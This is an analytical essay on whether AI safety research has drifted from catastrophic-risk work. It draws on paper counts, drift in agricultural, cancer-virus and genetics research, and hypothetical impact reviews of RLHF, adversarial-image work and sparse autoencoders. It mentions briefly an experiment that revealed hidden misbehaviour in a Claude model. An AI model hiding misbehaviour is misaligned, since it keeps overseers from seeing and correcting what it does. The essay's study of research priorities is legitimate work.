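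ETO finds so many safety papers partly because it looks far beyond the top conferences, but also because its definition is very wide. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines the field as research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. That covers explainability, bias, and robustness to noisy data. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists data poisoning and gender bias among the notable clusters.

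The definition doesn't cover everything in the narrow one, though. It normally leaves out research agendas and studies of indirect effects, such as how AI might eventually destabilise governments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did much to shape the field, might therefore not count, while a paper on gender bias in a hiring tool would. ETO trained a model to apply the definition. It warns that the model produces some false positives, and it treats the totals as estimates.

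Keyword searches find far fewer papers. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and analysed 608 publications from 1995 to June 2025. Many researchers whom ETO counts evidently use neither phrase.

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) instead searched for documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. They found 3,437, and AI was the largest theme among those they kept. But some of the documents used "existential risk" to mean something else, such as the threat an illness poses to a patient, and a paper on scheming may never use either phrase. Jehn and colleagues say that much more research is relevant to catastrophe than mentions it explicitly.

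Motive is another possible test. The maintainers of an older list, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, asked whether a paper would exist if concern about transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world as the industrial revolution did) had motivated no research. This test excludes safety work that would have happened anyway, which ETO's definition can't do, but it requires guessing other people's motives. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote a questionnaire on how research reduces existential risk, yet one maintainer considered his papers very borderline and would probably now leave them out, despite their quality.

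Counts of company research are harder to interpret because companies choose what to publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected papers published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. It included only research relevant to preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, so in one sense 100% of the 80 papers it found address large-scale risk.

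By topic, though, 31 of the 80 papers were about improving human feedback and 19 were about interpretability, together 62.5%. Nine papers on safety evaluations, three on power-seeking and one on model organisms come closest to the strict count, and they make up about 16%. There were no papers on control, but the companies may still have done such work, since Delaney and colleagues could include only what the companies had published as papers. They also considered which research the companies had reason to do, given its effects on reputation, regulation and products, and concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without outside funding.

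*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) compared safety with everything else the same three companies publish. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the item was about safety. The safety share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, and seemed to be rising slightly at DeepMind. Finke thought that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally.

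Readers found serious problems with Finke's study. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate site, which Finke had missed and promised to add. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its share. One reader thought the important figure was safety's share of research on the most advanced language models, and that outsiders couldn't calculate it because companies rarely publish work that makes those models more capable. Another said none of the companies did any safety work that could prevent extinction, which would make the answer zero for all three. Finke himself said the study accurately measured something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. The apparent decline at Anthropic is therefore poor evidence of drift.

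### What a count can show about drift

Topic is a poor guide to impact. A dangerous-capability evaluation that no company runs reduces no risk, but it still belongs in the strict count. The experiment that revealed hidden misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 would count as interpretability. Each count also weights all papers equally, so a paper whose method every developer adopts adds no more than a paper nobody reads.

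*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* gives an informal judgment of the papers' quality, which a count of topics leaves out. The writer, a former financial trader new to AI safety, started with about 350 papers, found about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had a language model select and summarise those that were clearly about safety. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers. The trader thinks that most of them aren't substantive and that their authors mostly write to win citations and jobs, but offers no tally to support this.

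Conference papers are also only part of the field's work. The team behind the 2026 count says its figures show how safety fits into machine learning, not the state of safety research as a whole, so finding only nine papers on control at three large conferences may not mean the field neglects the topic. If people who work on catastrophic risk are especially likely to skip conferences, the strict count will be too low.

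A falling share can also mean that newcomers have diluted the field. The 2026 team searched the full texts of the papers it could retrieve for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2026, 150 of 954 safety papers had such a link, or about 16%. Subtracting these from the totals for all years, about 600 of 2,300, leaves about 450 of 1,350 for earlier years, or a third. In 2019 alone, the figure was five of nine, but that is too few papers for a good comparison. The team says the dedicated groups' share is "slightly shrinking", but on these figures it has halved. The team also estimates that it missed about 10% of the links to organisations, which isn't enough to explain the drop.

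As a made-up example, suppose 20% of papers from the dedicated groups are on the strict topics, compared with 2% of all other papers. If the dedicated groups write a third of all papers, 8% of the total are on the strict topics. If they write a sixth, 5% are. The overall share falls by more than a third even though nobody has changed what they work on.

This dilution does no harm by itself, since the newcomers' papers are extra. It becomes a problem if funders and students start to copy the majority, or if the field's size convinces people that enough is being done about catastrophic risk. Based on its results, the 2026 team thinks that people who want to help should improve the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work, instead of only adding more papers and researchers.

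Separating drift from dilution would require tracking only the dedicated groups. If the strict share of their papers fell from year to year, newcomers couldn't be the cause. The 2026 team has already recorded the topic of each paper and the organisations behind it, so this wouldn't take much extra work.

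## Mission drift in research programmes outside AI

Counting papers can show that a field's topics have changed, but AI safety is too young for anyone to know the long-term harm of such a change. Some older research programmes have run for decades, and reviewers with access to their budgets and contracts have described what went wrong.

### Goal displacement

Sociologists described the problem long before AI safety existed. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, called it goal displacement, which happens when people start to value a means for its own sake and lose sight of its purpose. He was writing about bureaucracies, which teach officials devotion to rules in order to make them reliable. The officials come to treat the rules as absolute, and then can't adapt to cases the rule-makers didn't foresee. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who flew Admiral Byrd over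 the South Pole. American officials held up his citizenship because he hadn't lived in the country for five continuous years, even though he had spent part of that time in Antarctica on an American expedition.

Merton thought that people inside an organisation seldom fully notice this happening. He also thought it too simple to blame vested interests, because officials take pride in their craft and resist changes that outsiders impose. This explains, more charitably than Ngo does, how a researcher could spend a year improving a score that no longer means much. But Merton relied on anecdotes, and his officials were following other people's rules, whereas scientists have more say in what they do. Research programmes also depend on outside money, which can lead them away from their goals even if nobody inside has confused means with ends.

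### Crop research and earmarked money

The best-documented case is the CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres that governments and foundations set up in 1971. It grew out of the work behind the Green Revolution, which spread high-yielding crops through poor countries. A former chairman described its mission as increasing "the pile of rice on the plates of food-short consumers". By 1998 the official mission also included partnerships, policy support and natural resource management.

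*The CGIAR at 31* (2003), by the World Bank's evaluation unit, found that the network had become less focused on raising agricultural productivity. The table shows average yearly changes from 1992 to 2001, after inflation. The last column shows the total change over nine years at those rates.

| | Change per year | Change over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on research to raise productivity | −6.5% | about −45% |
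| Spending on policy and the environment | +3.1% | about +32% |
| Total contributions to the network | −1.8% | about −15% |

A shrinking budget therefore explains only a small part of the fall in productivity research. The evaluators attributed much of the rest to restricted funding, which donors give for a particular centre, region or project. It rose from 36% of total funding in 1992 to 57% in 2001. For every $100 the network received in 1992, it received about $85 in 2001, adjusted for inflation, and the amount it could spend as it chose fell from $64 to about $37.

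Donors earmarked funds for several reasons. Plant breeding had become unpopular with voters in some donor countries, partly because of the Green Revolution's reputation, and environmental groups were gaining influence. Many poor countries had also neglected their own agricultural research, so donors paid the centres to do local work that national institutes should have done.

The World Bank made this worse when it stopped using its own contribution to fill gaps between what the network's scientific advisers recommended and what other donors gave. After a funding crisis in 1993–94, it began to match other donors' contributions, whatever they were for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advisers wanted $10 million for plant breeding and $4 million for policy work, and other donors gave $6 million to each. If the bank had $4 million to spend, it would once have given it all to breeding,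 closing the gap. Under matching, it would give $2 million to each, leaving breeding $2 million short and policy work with twice what the advisers wanted.

Some of the change was a deliberate choice rather than drift. The bank's management called the claim about lost focus potentially too sweeping, because the CGIAR had added natural resources to its strategy around 1990 on the advice of several expert panels and with donors' support. But management agreed that restricted funding had diverted centres from their core research, a change nobody had decided on.

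It is harder to show that the shift did harm. Growth in cereal yields in developing countries slowed from 2.9% a year in 1967–82 to 1.9% in 1982–97, according to the World Bank, but most of that slowdown came too early for spending cuts in the 1990s to have caused it. The evaluators also knew much more about the returns to plant breeding than about the returns to the newer work, which few people had evaluated. A supporter of the newer work could accuse the evaluators, too, of favouring what is easy to measure, since harvests are easier to measure than the effects of better policy.

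An outside committee that advised the evaluators was blunter, comparing the CGIAR to a common pasture that each user overgrazes (Hayami, Lipton and Mule, 2003, *OED's Advisory Committee Report*). Each donor funded its own priorities, each centre pursued the money, and together they damaged a programme they all valued. The committee proposed that donors stop earmarking most of their money in return for regular evaluations and spending decisions based on scientific advice. It also observed that the network had often ignored or put off the advice of earlier reviews. A footnote listed the usual replies to an evaluation: we are already doing it, we did it long ago, and you are wrong. The bank's management had partly given the first reply, noting that many of the recommendations reflected steps already taken or planned.

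The CGIAR did reform its governance, but it replaced its scientific advisers with a council that would mainly check the quality of the science and have little say over funding. The evaluators doubted that this would work. Fowler and Coffey (2026) still complain in *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* that many centres have strayed from their core work. The CGIAR's current strategy has eight science programmes, three "accelerators" and five impact areas covering 13 concepts. Only about a third of its funds go to the network as a whole or to its established initiatives. In 2001, 43% of its funds were unrestricted. The two measures aren't quite the same, but there is no sign in them that donors have relaxed their control, although the budget has grown to about $1 billion.

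Fowler and Coffey have supported the CGIAR for decades and lead organisations that promote this kind of research, so they aren't neutral about its priorities. They also report that its plant breeding has returned about $10 for every $1 spent, which suggests that a programme can drift for thirty years and still do a great deal of good.

### The search for human cancer viruses

The US National Cancer Institute's virus programme had a clear aim from the start. In 1953 researchers confirmed Ludwik Gross's finding that a virus could cause leukaemia in mice. According to Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, the institute wanted to know whether viruses caused any human cancers and, if so, whether vaccines could prevent them. This was a short theory of impact, and the institute planned the work in detail. In the early 1960s it began to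 supplement grants, for which scientists propose their own projects, with contracts that served a central plan. The programme became known as the Special Virus Cancer Program.

As criticism grew among outside scientists and within the institute, its advisory board set up a nine-member committee under Norton Zinder in 1973 to review the programme. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (1974) summarises the committee's findings. Most members of the groups that reviewed contracts also held generous contracts, and until the previous June contractors had often sat on the committee that reviewed their own. In fiscal 1972 the programme spent $42 million on 131 contracts, about $320,000 each, while the institute's other virology grants averaged $70,000. The committee thought the programme had become an end in itself, "its existence justifying its further existence",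 because its direct targets had been "fuzzy" since 1964 while its money kept growing. This resembles Merton's account of how means become ends.

The committee still thought the scientific idea was sound and the amount of money appropriate, but it wanted more scientists to have a chance at it. It recommended filling more than half of each review group with people from outside the institute, and ending all existing contracts over three years so that anyone could compete for new ones. But it wanted to keep the programme's supply of standard viruses, cells and animals, which would have been hard to provide through small grants. Comparing the average sizes of contracts and grants is therefore not a fair way to compare their value.

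The advisory board adopted the recommendations as policy and, according to the Cancer History Project, kept a subcommittee to check on them. The Cancer Letter's *Anticancer Vaccine Trials Due in Three-Four Years* partly credits the Zinder report for what it calls a new era for the programme, and its headline shows that vaccines were still a goal. This is good evidence that the institute acted on the review, but it doesn't show that the science improved.

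The programme is best known for results it wasn't looking for. Animal cancer viruses carry genes that turn cells cancerous, and scientists learned that human cells contain counterparts of these genes. In 1982 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, called it an unfair misconception that the programme had failed, citing the human counterparts as a reason. Baker also quotes scientists who say its tools and training made it possible to recognise that a virus caused AIDS. Baker worked at the institute and is defending its record, but the people he quotes knew the science well. Their statements still don't show that the same money, spent more openly, would have produced less.

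This history complicates both sides of the argument about AI safety. The programme became self-serving despite its stated purpose and elaborate planning, as Ngo might have predicted. But the value of its discoveries didn't excuse the way it awarded contracts, and an outside review found the problem within a year.

### Genes that nobody studies

Most genetics laboratories end up studying the same genes, although no central office directs them to. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) reports that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature or known function. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties could account for much of the difference in attention. Together with what scientists know about related genes in laboratory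 organisms, these properties accurately predicted how many papers existed on a human gene, when the first appeared, and how much money the US National Institutes of Health awarded for work on it. Neglecting so many genes might be sensible if scientists had already found the important ones. Part of the pattern could also be good judgment, since a gene that is active in many tissues is easier to detect and may matter more.

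Genome-wide experiments provide a better test because they measure thousands of genes at once, so researchers don't have to choose which genes to study beforehand. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) reports that neglected genes often turn up in the results, but researchers drop them when they summarise and write up their findings, and later papers mostly don't return to them. Similarly, according to *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020), scientists early in the pandemic ignored genes that genome-wide data had linked to the disease unless those genes were already well studied. The paper couldn't establish how much any single gene mattered for COVID-19.

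Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) asked whether this kind of narrowing does any harm in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. They started with a model of how a decent result can discourage people from looking for a better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two teams have two years and both know of a gene worth 40 points a year to whoever works on it. Another, untested gene has a 30% chance of being worth 100 points a year and is otherwise worthless. A team that tests it in the first year expects 30 points, 10 fewer than the known gene offers. In the second year both teams know the result and can choose the better gene, so each expects 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 points. Over the two years, the team that ran the test expects 88 points and a team that stayed with the known gene in the first year expects 98. If neither runs the test, each gets 80. Both teams are therefore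 better off if one of them runs it, but each would prefer the other to do so.

In a pre-registered online experiment, telling participants the value of an attractive project lowered their payoffs and led to fewer breakthroughs. Hoelzemann and colleagues attribute this to the same kind of free-riding.

They then looked at real research on genes and disease. Comparing diseases directly would be misleading, because those with promising early results may differ from the rest in other ways. They therefore relied on a chance difference between genes. Some human genes have a counterpart in laboratory mice, which makes them cheaper to study, so scientists collected data on them first. Diseases with early evidence of a promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where early attempts had failed. For example, if 40 out of 100 diseases with early failures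 led to a breakthrough, only 24 out of 100 with a promising early gene would. Competition between researchers reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The estimate depends on a mouse counterpart affecting breakthroughs only through the early data. If genes with mouse counterparts also matter less in human disease, the true effect is smaller. Still, this is much stronger evidence for the streetlight effect than Wentworth's invented characters.

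Genetics researchers have kept studying the same genes even when their own data suggested studying others. This isn't drift, because the field never set out to study every gene. Complaints don't seem to have helped much, as papers were still reporting the pattern ten years after the 2014 paper.

### Preparing for pandemics

Work on dangerous pathogens raises a different worry, that protective research adds to the hazard. In 2011 news spread that two groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people. Supporters said the work would help governments recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Critics said that a laboratory accident or a malicious copycat could start a pandemic, and that safer research could provide most of the benefits.

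A US advisory board first asked journals to leave out key details, then supported publication of revised papers, which appeared in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work for about a year. In 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with reviews of individual projects. A presidential order in May 2025 halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a stricter policy.

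The record doesn't show drift here either. The researchers kept the purpose they had announced, and the dispute is about whether the work serves it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, so the project would have to save more than 1,000 lives to be worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, it would have to save more than one life. Nobody can check such a small probability by watching a few laboratories for a few years, so we can't tell whether the pauses and reviews have helped.

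The debate over pathogen experiments is the closest parallel to the argument over RLHF, where supporters and critics also disagree mainly about side effects and about what others would have done. But a government can review a pathogen experiment before it begins, and relatively few laboratories can do one, whereas a training method for language models can spread to every developer as soon as someone publishes it.

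### What carries over to AI safety

The CGIAR's experience with earmarked money probably applies to AI safety. The network moved away from plant breeding without its breeders having to change their minds. A company that funds its own safety team is in some ways like a donor with a favourite project, since it has good reason to pay for work that its next product needs. The independent part of the field depends on a few donors, whereas the CGIAR has 62 members, each with something close to a veto. A few donors could agree on priorities much more easily, but they could also all make the same mistake.

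Small fields also risk the conflicts of interest that Zinder found, because the people best able to judge a project may be working on something similar or hoping for money from the same source. The institute dealt with this by bringing in outsiders. AI safety could do the same, but Wentworth and Christiano would disagree about which outsiders understood the problem.

The virus programme's unplanned discoveries are less reassuring for AI safety. Almost all of them were welcome, because learning how cells become cancerous doesn't give anyone cancer. An unplanned discovery in AI safety may be a way to make models more capable. AI safety may also have less time to recover from drift. The World Bank's evaluators reported on the CGIAR in 2003, and the CGIAR's supporters were still asking for much the same changes in 2026.

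AI safety research differs from these programmes most in how people can measure success. Evaluators of crop research can compare harvests with and without a new variety and count the hectares that farmers plant with it. The virus programme was looking for something that scientists could eventually find or fail to find. If AI safety research succeeds, a catastrophe doesn't happen, but we would see the same thing if the danger had always been small or hadn't arrived yet. The nearest substitutes are scores on present models, which can mislead in the ways that safety benchmarks and interpretability metrics have. An evaluator who tried to do for AI safety what the World Bank did for the CGIAR could add up the spending on each topic, but would have no outcome measure like crop yields to compare it with.

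Better measures might not have been enough to prevent mission drift. The CGIAR's donors moved their money away from plant breeding even though it had the best-documented returns.

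## Would impact scrutiny have caught the drift?

Reviewers of the CGIAR and the cancer virus programme could study years of budgets and contracts. A reviewer assessing a safety project before it starts has little more than the researcher's account of what it will do. The case for impact scrutiny depends on whether a reviewer could have identified the disappointing projects from so little evidence, and whether anybody would have acted on the warning.

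A fair test puts the same five questions to each project and accepts only answers that people could have given at the time:

- What risk does the work reduce?
- By what steps?
- What else does the work make possible?
- Who would do it anyway?
- What result would end it?

The table applies them to RLHF, to research on small changes to images, and to sparse autoencoders. "Alarm" marks an honest answer that should have worried a reviewer.

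| Question | RLHF, 2017 | Small changes to images, 2018 | Sparse autoencoders, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | AI that pursues a badly written goal | Alarm: no realistic attacker | A model that hides its intentions |
| Steps | Plausible, but the later ones were only proposals | Alarm: success didn't carry over to other attacks | Plausible, but nobody knew how to get from features to deception |
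| Side effects | Alarm: useful for much of machine learning | Few | Few that anyone could point to |
| Others | Several groups had tried small versions | Alarm: over fifty papers used the same rules | Few so far |
| Stopping | No condition in the paper | No agreed condition, though a cheap test existed | Unclear, and the obvious comparison came in 2025 |

### RLHF in 2017

Christiano and colleagues were open about the side effects, writing that their method could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". Training an agent on an Atari game took about a day and cost roughly $25 in computing. The human judgments took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The researchers expected diminishing returns from reducing the amount of feedback further, because it was already so cheap. A reviewer who read this should have asked who else would want a cheap way to train AI on tasks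 that nobody can score.

Before the experiment, the same reviewer would probably not have asked anything like this. Most researchers then thought the method was impractical, so a panel of them might have rejected the project as a waste of time, but probably not as dangerous. A review after the first result would therefore have been much more useful than one before it.

Somebody else would probably have developed RLHF eventually. Others had already tried the idea on simpler problems. Oliver Habryka recalls defenders of RLHF telling him that the work would probably not happen without them, whereas Christiano says he always expected somebody to do it. If each side had recorded a forecast in 2017, we would know what they believed then.

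RLHF is the hardest case for people who want theories of impact, because it already had one. Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015. He expected the basic method to run into trouble, could explain why, and had planned what to build next. The chatbot boom still followed, and people dispute how much his work contributed to it. Requiring researchers to state a theory of impact would have changed nothing, because he could already provide one.

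His plan did include dates that could have served as a stopping rule. He planned the language-model version for mid-2018 and a first prototype of amplification, his own scheme for scalable oversight, for around the end of that year. He says both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Counting from mid-2017, the 18 months he allowed for amplification became about 45, ending in early 2021, when he left OpenAI.

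Suppose he had written in 2017 that his team would stop improving RLHF and explain what had gone wrong if no such prototype was working by the end of 2019, a year late. That date fell after the team's first experiments with language models but before InstructGPT. The deadline would have made any failure of his theory public, whereas a theory stated once only has to sound plausible at the time.

The rule might not have worked. Christiano could have said, sincerely and correctly, that the models were still too small for amplification or debate. But colleagues could have asked why the team was still improving RLHF instead of waiting for bigger models, which is close to the objection he later found most compelling.

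A stopping rule also needs someone to enforce it. Christiano weighed the objections to RLHF himself and found them unpersuasive. Habryka says that from about 2021 he told people RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI, but he had no authority over anyone's project. If his memory is right, someone outside the work saw the problem before ChatGPT came out, and it made no difference.

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo writes that very little separates OpenAI's papers on RLHF from what a farsighted capabilities researcher would have done. He says this with hindsight, but a reviewer could ask researchers, without forecasting anything, what they would do differently if they only wanted a better product. In 2017, Christiano could have answered that he planned to move on to amplification. That answer would have been much weaker by 2020, when RLHF was nearly ready for products and amplification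 was still limited to simple settings.

### Small changes to images in 2018

In this case, Gilmer and colleagues did carry out the review. They examined the attacks that papers on bounded changes had used to justify the research and asked whether a real attacker would bother with them.

The most common example was a stop sign that an attacker subtly alters so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works every time. Signs also fall down in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray that makes the number plate unreadable in photographs. A forger who tricks a cash machine into misreading a cheque will be caught when a bank clerk looks at the picture. The team searched for a real product or service where the attacker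 needed a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

Asking about the steps would also have revealed a problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the limit on pixel changes meant it as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 there was good evidence that they didn't. The best defence for pictures of handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it within the limit. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and changed only the background, leaving the digit readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also defeated it, typically within about six tries.

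Anyone could have written that test into a grant as a stopping condition, so that researchers would stop claiming the best defence improves security if it fails as soon as the attacker changes the background. The condition wouldn't have ended all the research. Ian Goodfellow, one of the reviewers, noted that studying small changes can be useful basic research and may benefit security later. An honest applicant could have given that reason instead, and a reviewer should have accepted it.

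Other researchers had already shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. Gilmer's team, which included a founder of the field, made specific criticisms. Yet in 2025 Rando and colleagues still complained that the basic problem was largely unsolved and that many teams tested their defences badly. The 2018 review may have prevented some bad papers, though nobody could count them. But an early, correct warning from respected researchers was not enough to change the field's habits.

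### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

An honest application to work on sparse autoencoders in 2023 would probably have passed impact scrutiny. The risk it addressed was serious, the tool was new, and there was little reason to expect it to speed up AI. Segerie had already objected that danger usually comes from many harmless parts working together, so a list of features might not reveal it. But a reviewer could reasonably have answered that the only way to find out was to build the tool.

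Asking applicants what result would lead them to end the work could have saved time. Linear probes were already familiar, so an applicant could have promised to compare them with autoencoders on a practical task within a year of having an autoencoder for a full-sized model. An earlier comparison might have been misleading, since some of the first successes came from tiny models. With that promise, DeepMind's disappointing result would probably have come months sooner, though the comparison would have taken some effort that researchers would rather have spent improving the autoencoders.

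The autoencoders also show that the stakes of drift vary widely. Critics say at worst that the field invested too much in them. A reviewer who missed that lost some researchers' time, whereas one who missed the problem with RLHF may have lost months of preparation for dangerous AI.

The test has a serious flaw because it includes only projects that critics think went wrong. The same questions would also have raised alarms about work that some people now admire, such as agent foundations. In 2018 the field's leading institute, MIRI, discouraged people from linking its research directly to applications, so an honest answer to the question about steps would have been that nobody knew them. Yet Ngo is now excited about agent foundations as a way to align AI built from neural networks. A reviewer who rejected everything would have caught all three disappointments, so we also need to know how often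 scrutiny would stop good work.

### What the errors cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that funders receive 100 proposals and 30 of them would drift. Reviewers flag 60% of those 30 and 20% of the other 70. That is 18 projects that would drift and 14 that would not, so 44% of the flags are wrong. Of the 68 proposals that pass, 12 would drift, or about 18%, compared with 30% before the review.

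Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose funders stop every flagged project, and stopping a drifting one saves one unit of value. The review then does more good than harm if stopping a good project loses less than 18/14, or about 1.3, units. The last column of the table gives this limit under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Drifting projects | Reviewers flag (drifting / good) | Drifting projects stopped | Good projects stopped | Scrutiny pays if a good project is worth less than |
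|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 60% / 20% | 18 | 14 | 1.3 |
| Drift is rare | 10 | 60% / 20% | 6 | 18 | 0.3 |
| Drift is common | 60 | 60% / 20% | 36 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Applicants learn what reviewers like | 30 | 30% / 20% | 9 | 14 | 0.6 |
| Reviewers have better evidence | 30 | 80% / 10% | 24 | 7 | 3.4 |
| Reviewers guess | 30 | 30% / 30% | 9 | 21 | 0.4 |

People should therefore want strict review, even by mediocre reviewers, if they think most safety work has drifted, but not if they think drift is rare. That is a problem, because reviewers are supposed to help settle how common drift is. Ngo would expect the row where applicants learn what reviewers like. In that row, clever applicants write better answers each year, and the flags catch half as many bad projects but harm good projects as much as before.

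The effort spent on reviewing matters less. If each review takes 0.02 units, all 100 take 2, and the limit in the starting case falls from 1.3 to about 1.1.

The averages can hide one very good project. Suppose one of the 70 good projects is worth 100 units and the others are worth one each. The average is then about 2.4, so stopping 14 of them loses about 34 units on average, while the review saves only 18. The real loss is probably larger, since reviewers are more likely to flag a strange, original project than an ordinary one. But a project can also be unusually harmful. If one of the 30 drifting projects does 100 units of damage and the others do one each, the review saves about 77 units on average and is worthwhile again. RLHF's critics think it belongs among the very harmful projects, and Christiano would put it among the valuable ones.

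Funders can stop far fewer good projects by testing flagged projects before deciding whether to end them. Suppose each flagged project gets a short trial costing a tenth of a unit, such as comparing an autoencoder with a linear probe. If the trials stop 80% of the drifting projects and 10% of the good ones, they end about 14 drifting projects and one or two good ones, and the 32 trials cost 3.2 units. The review is then worth doing unless a good project is worth more than about eight units. Trials catch fewer drifting projects than stopping every flagged project would, so they are the worse choice if a good project is worth only about half a unit or less. Some research can't be tested this way; for example, no short trial would have shown whether agent foundations was on the right track.

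Christiano thinks good projects are often worth a lot, partly because of what would replace them. He says the implied alternative to work like his is an alignment community that deliberately avoids anything that would make AI useful, and perhaps avoids engineering altogether. Such a community would have no practice at turning ideas into working systems when it needed to. A reviewer who judges proposals one at a time will miss this loss, because it doesn't come from any one project.

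### MIRI's policy of withholding results

MIRI, the institute behind much of the early alignment theory, has tried an unusually strict form of scrutiny that covered only side effects. Nate Soares, who ran the institute, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

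Soares explained the worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations safer but not faster, and MIRI would want to publish an idea like that as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning, and an idea like that might help capabilities years later. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind a new insight was, so MIRI would wait, possibly for a long time.

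Ngo praises the policy as a sacrifice of prestige, which it partly was, but Soares also expected it to make research faster and more pleasant. MIRI's staff had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing outside. He also thought they would spend less time explaining themselves, which he admitted MIRI had never been good at and said was now not even a priority.

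The policy therefore led MIRI to examine more strictly what else each result might make possible. But it also made it almost impossible for outsiders to check whether the research was leading anywhere, so they had to trust the researchers.

In this case the insiders did stop. MIRI was known for its confidence, but it publicly gave up its favourite project after about three years. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the research directions MIRI had described in 2018 had produced less concrete progress than it expected, and that it was scaling them back. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* quotes Soares as saying that the research, which began in 2017, had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

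This is good evidence that self-assessment can work, even without outside critics. But admitting failure was easier for MIRI because its funding was healthy that winter and it wasn't running a fundraiser, so the admission didn't threaten anybody's salary. A researcher whose grant is about to run out would find it much harder to write the same announcement. Outsiders also can't tell whether three years was quick or slow, because they can't see what Soares and Yudkowsky knew in 2018 or 2019.

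In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one MIRI employee gave the personal opinion that an ambitious research push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated the push to 2020–21, so they may have meant a later effort or misremembered the date. Either way, the comment is a reason not to judge scrutiny by results, since a good bet can fail and a reviewer who approved it would not necessarily have made a mistake.

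Nobody outside MIRI can measure whether its secrecy prevented any harm, but Soares's reasoning suggests that it prevented little. He wrote that withholding research matters less if ordinary deep learning is already close to general AI, because MIRI's insights would have no time to influence capabilities. Deep learning has since advanced very quickly without those insights. Soares couldn't have known in 2018 that it would, and people at MIRI disagreed then about how much time was left. He said he wouldn't feel comfortable with a policy that was safe only if little time remained.

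### Forms, applications and a possible experiment

The X-Risk Sheet is a more ordinary kind of scrutiny and much easier to copy. Hendrycks and Mazeika offered it to researchers analysing their own papers and to outsiders judging them. Their worked examples can't show whether the sheet's questions would change anyone's plans, because they cover finished papers. To learn that, we would need sheets that researchers filled in before starting, and a record of the projects they then altered or dropped. Even if thousands of researchers filled in the sheet after finishing their papers, it might have no effect.

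Funders' application forms raise the same difficulty. When a form asks how a project will reduce risk, some applicants may choose a better project, while others may just write a better justification for the one they had already chosen. Funders can't tell which happened by looking at the projects they funded. They could learn more by keeping the answers, including those from rejected applicants, and comparing them with what happened three years later. The comparison would be most informative if applicants also wrote down at the start what would make them stop the project.

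The decisions at MIRI and DeepMind to stop don't show that scrutiny works either, because they are single cases with nothing to compare them with. A funder or training programme could test this properly by choosing half of its projects at random and having those researchers answer the five questions with an outside reviewer before they begin. The other projects would start as usual. Judges who didn't know which group a project was in would later decide whether it had drifted.

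The experiment would have to be fairly large. If the questions reduced drift from 30% of projects to 20%, a trial would need about 290 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is about 580 projects in total, or nearly five cohorts of the size MATS recently admitted. The funder would also have to choose the judges, and a panel picked by Wentworth would probably find much more drift than one picked by Marks.
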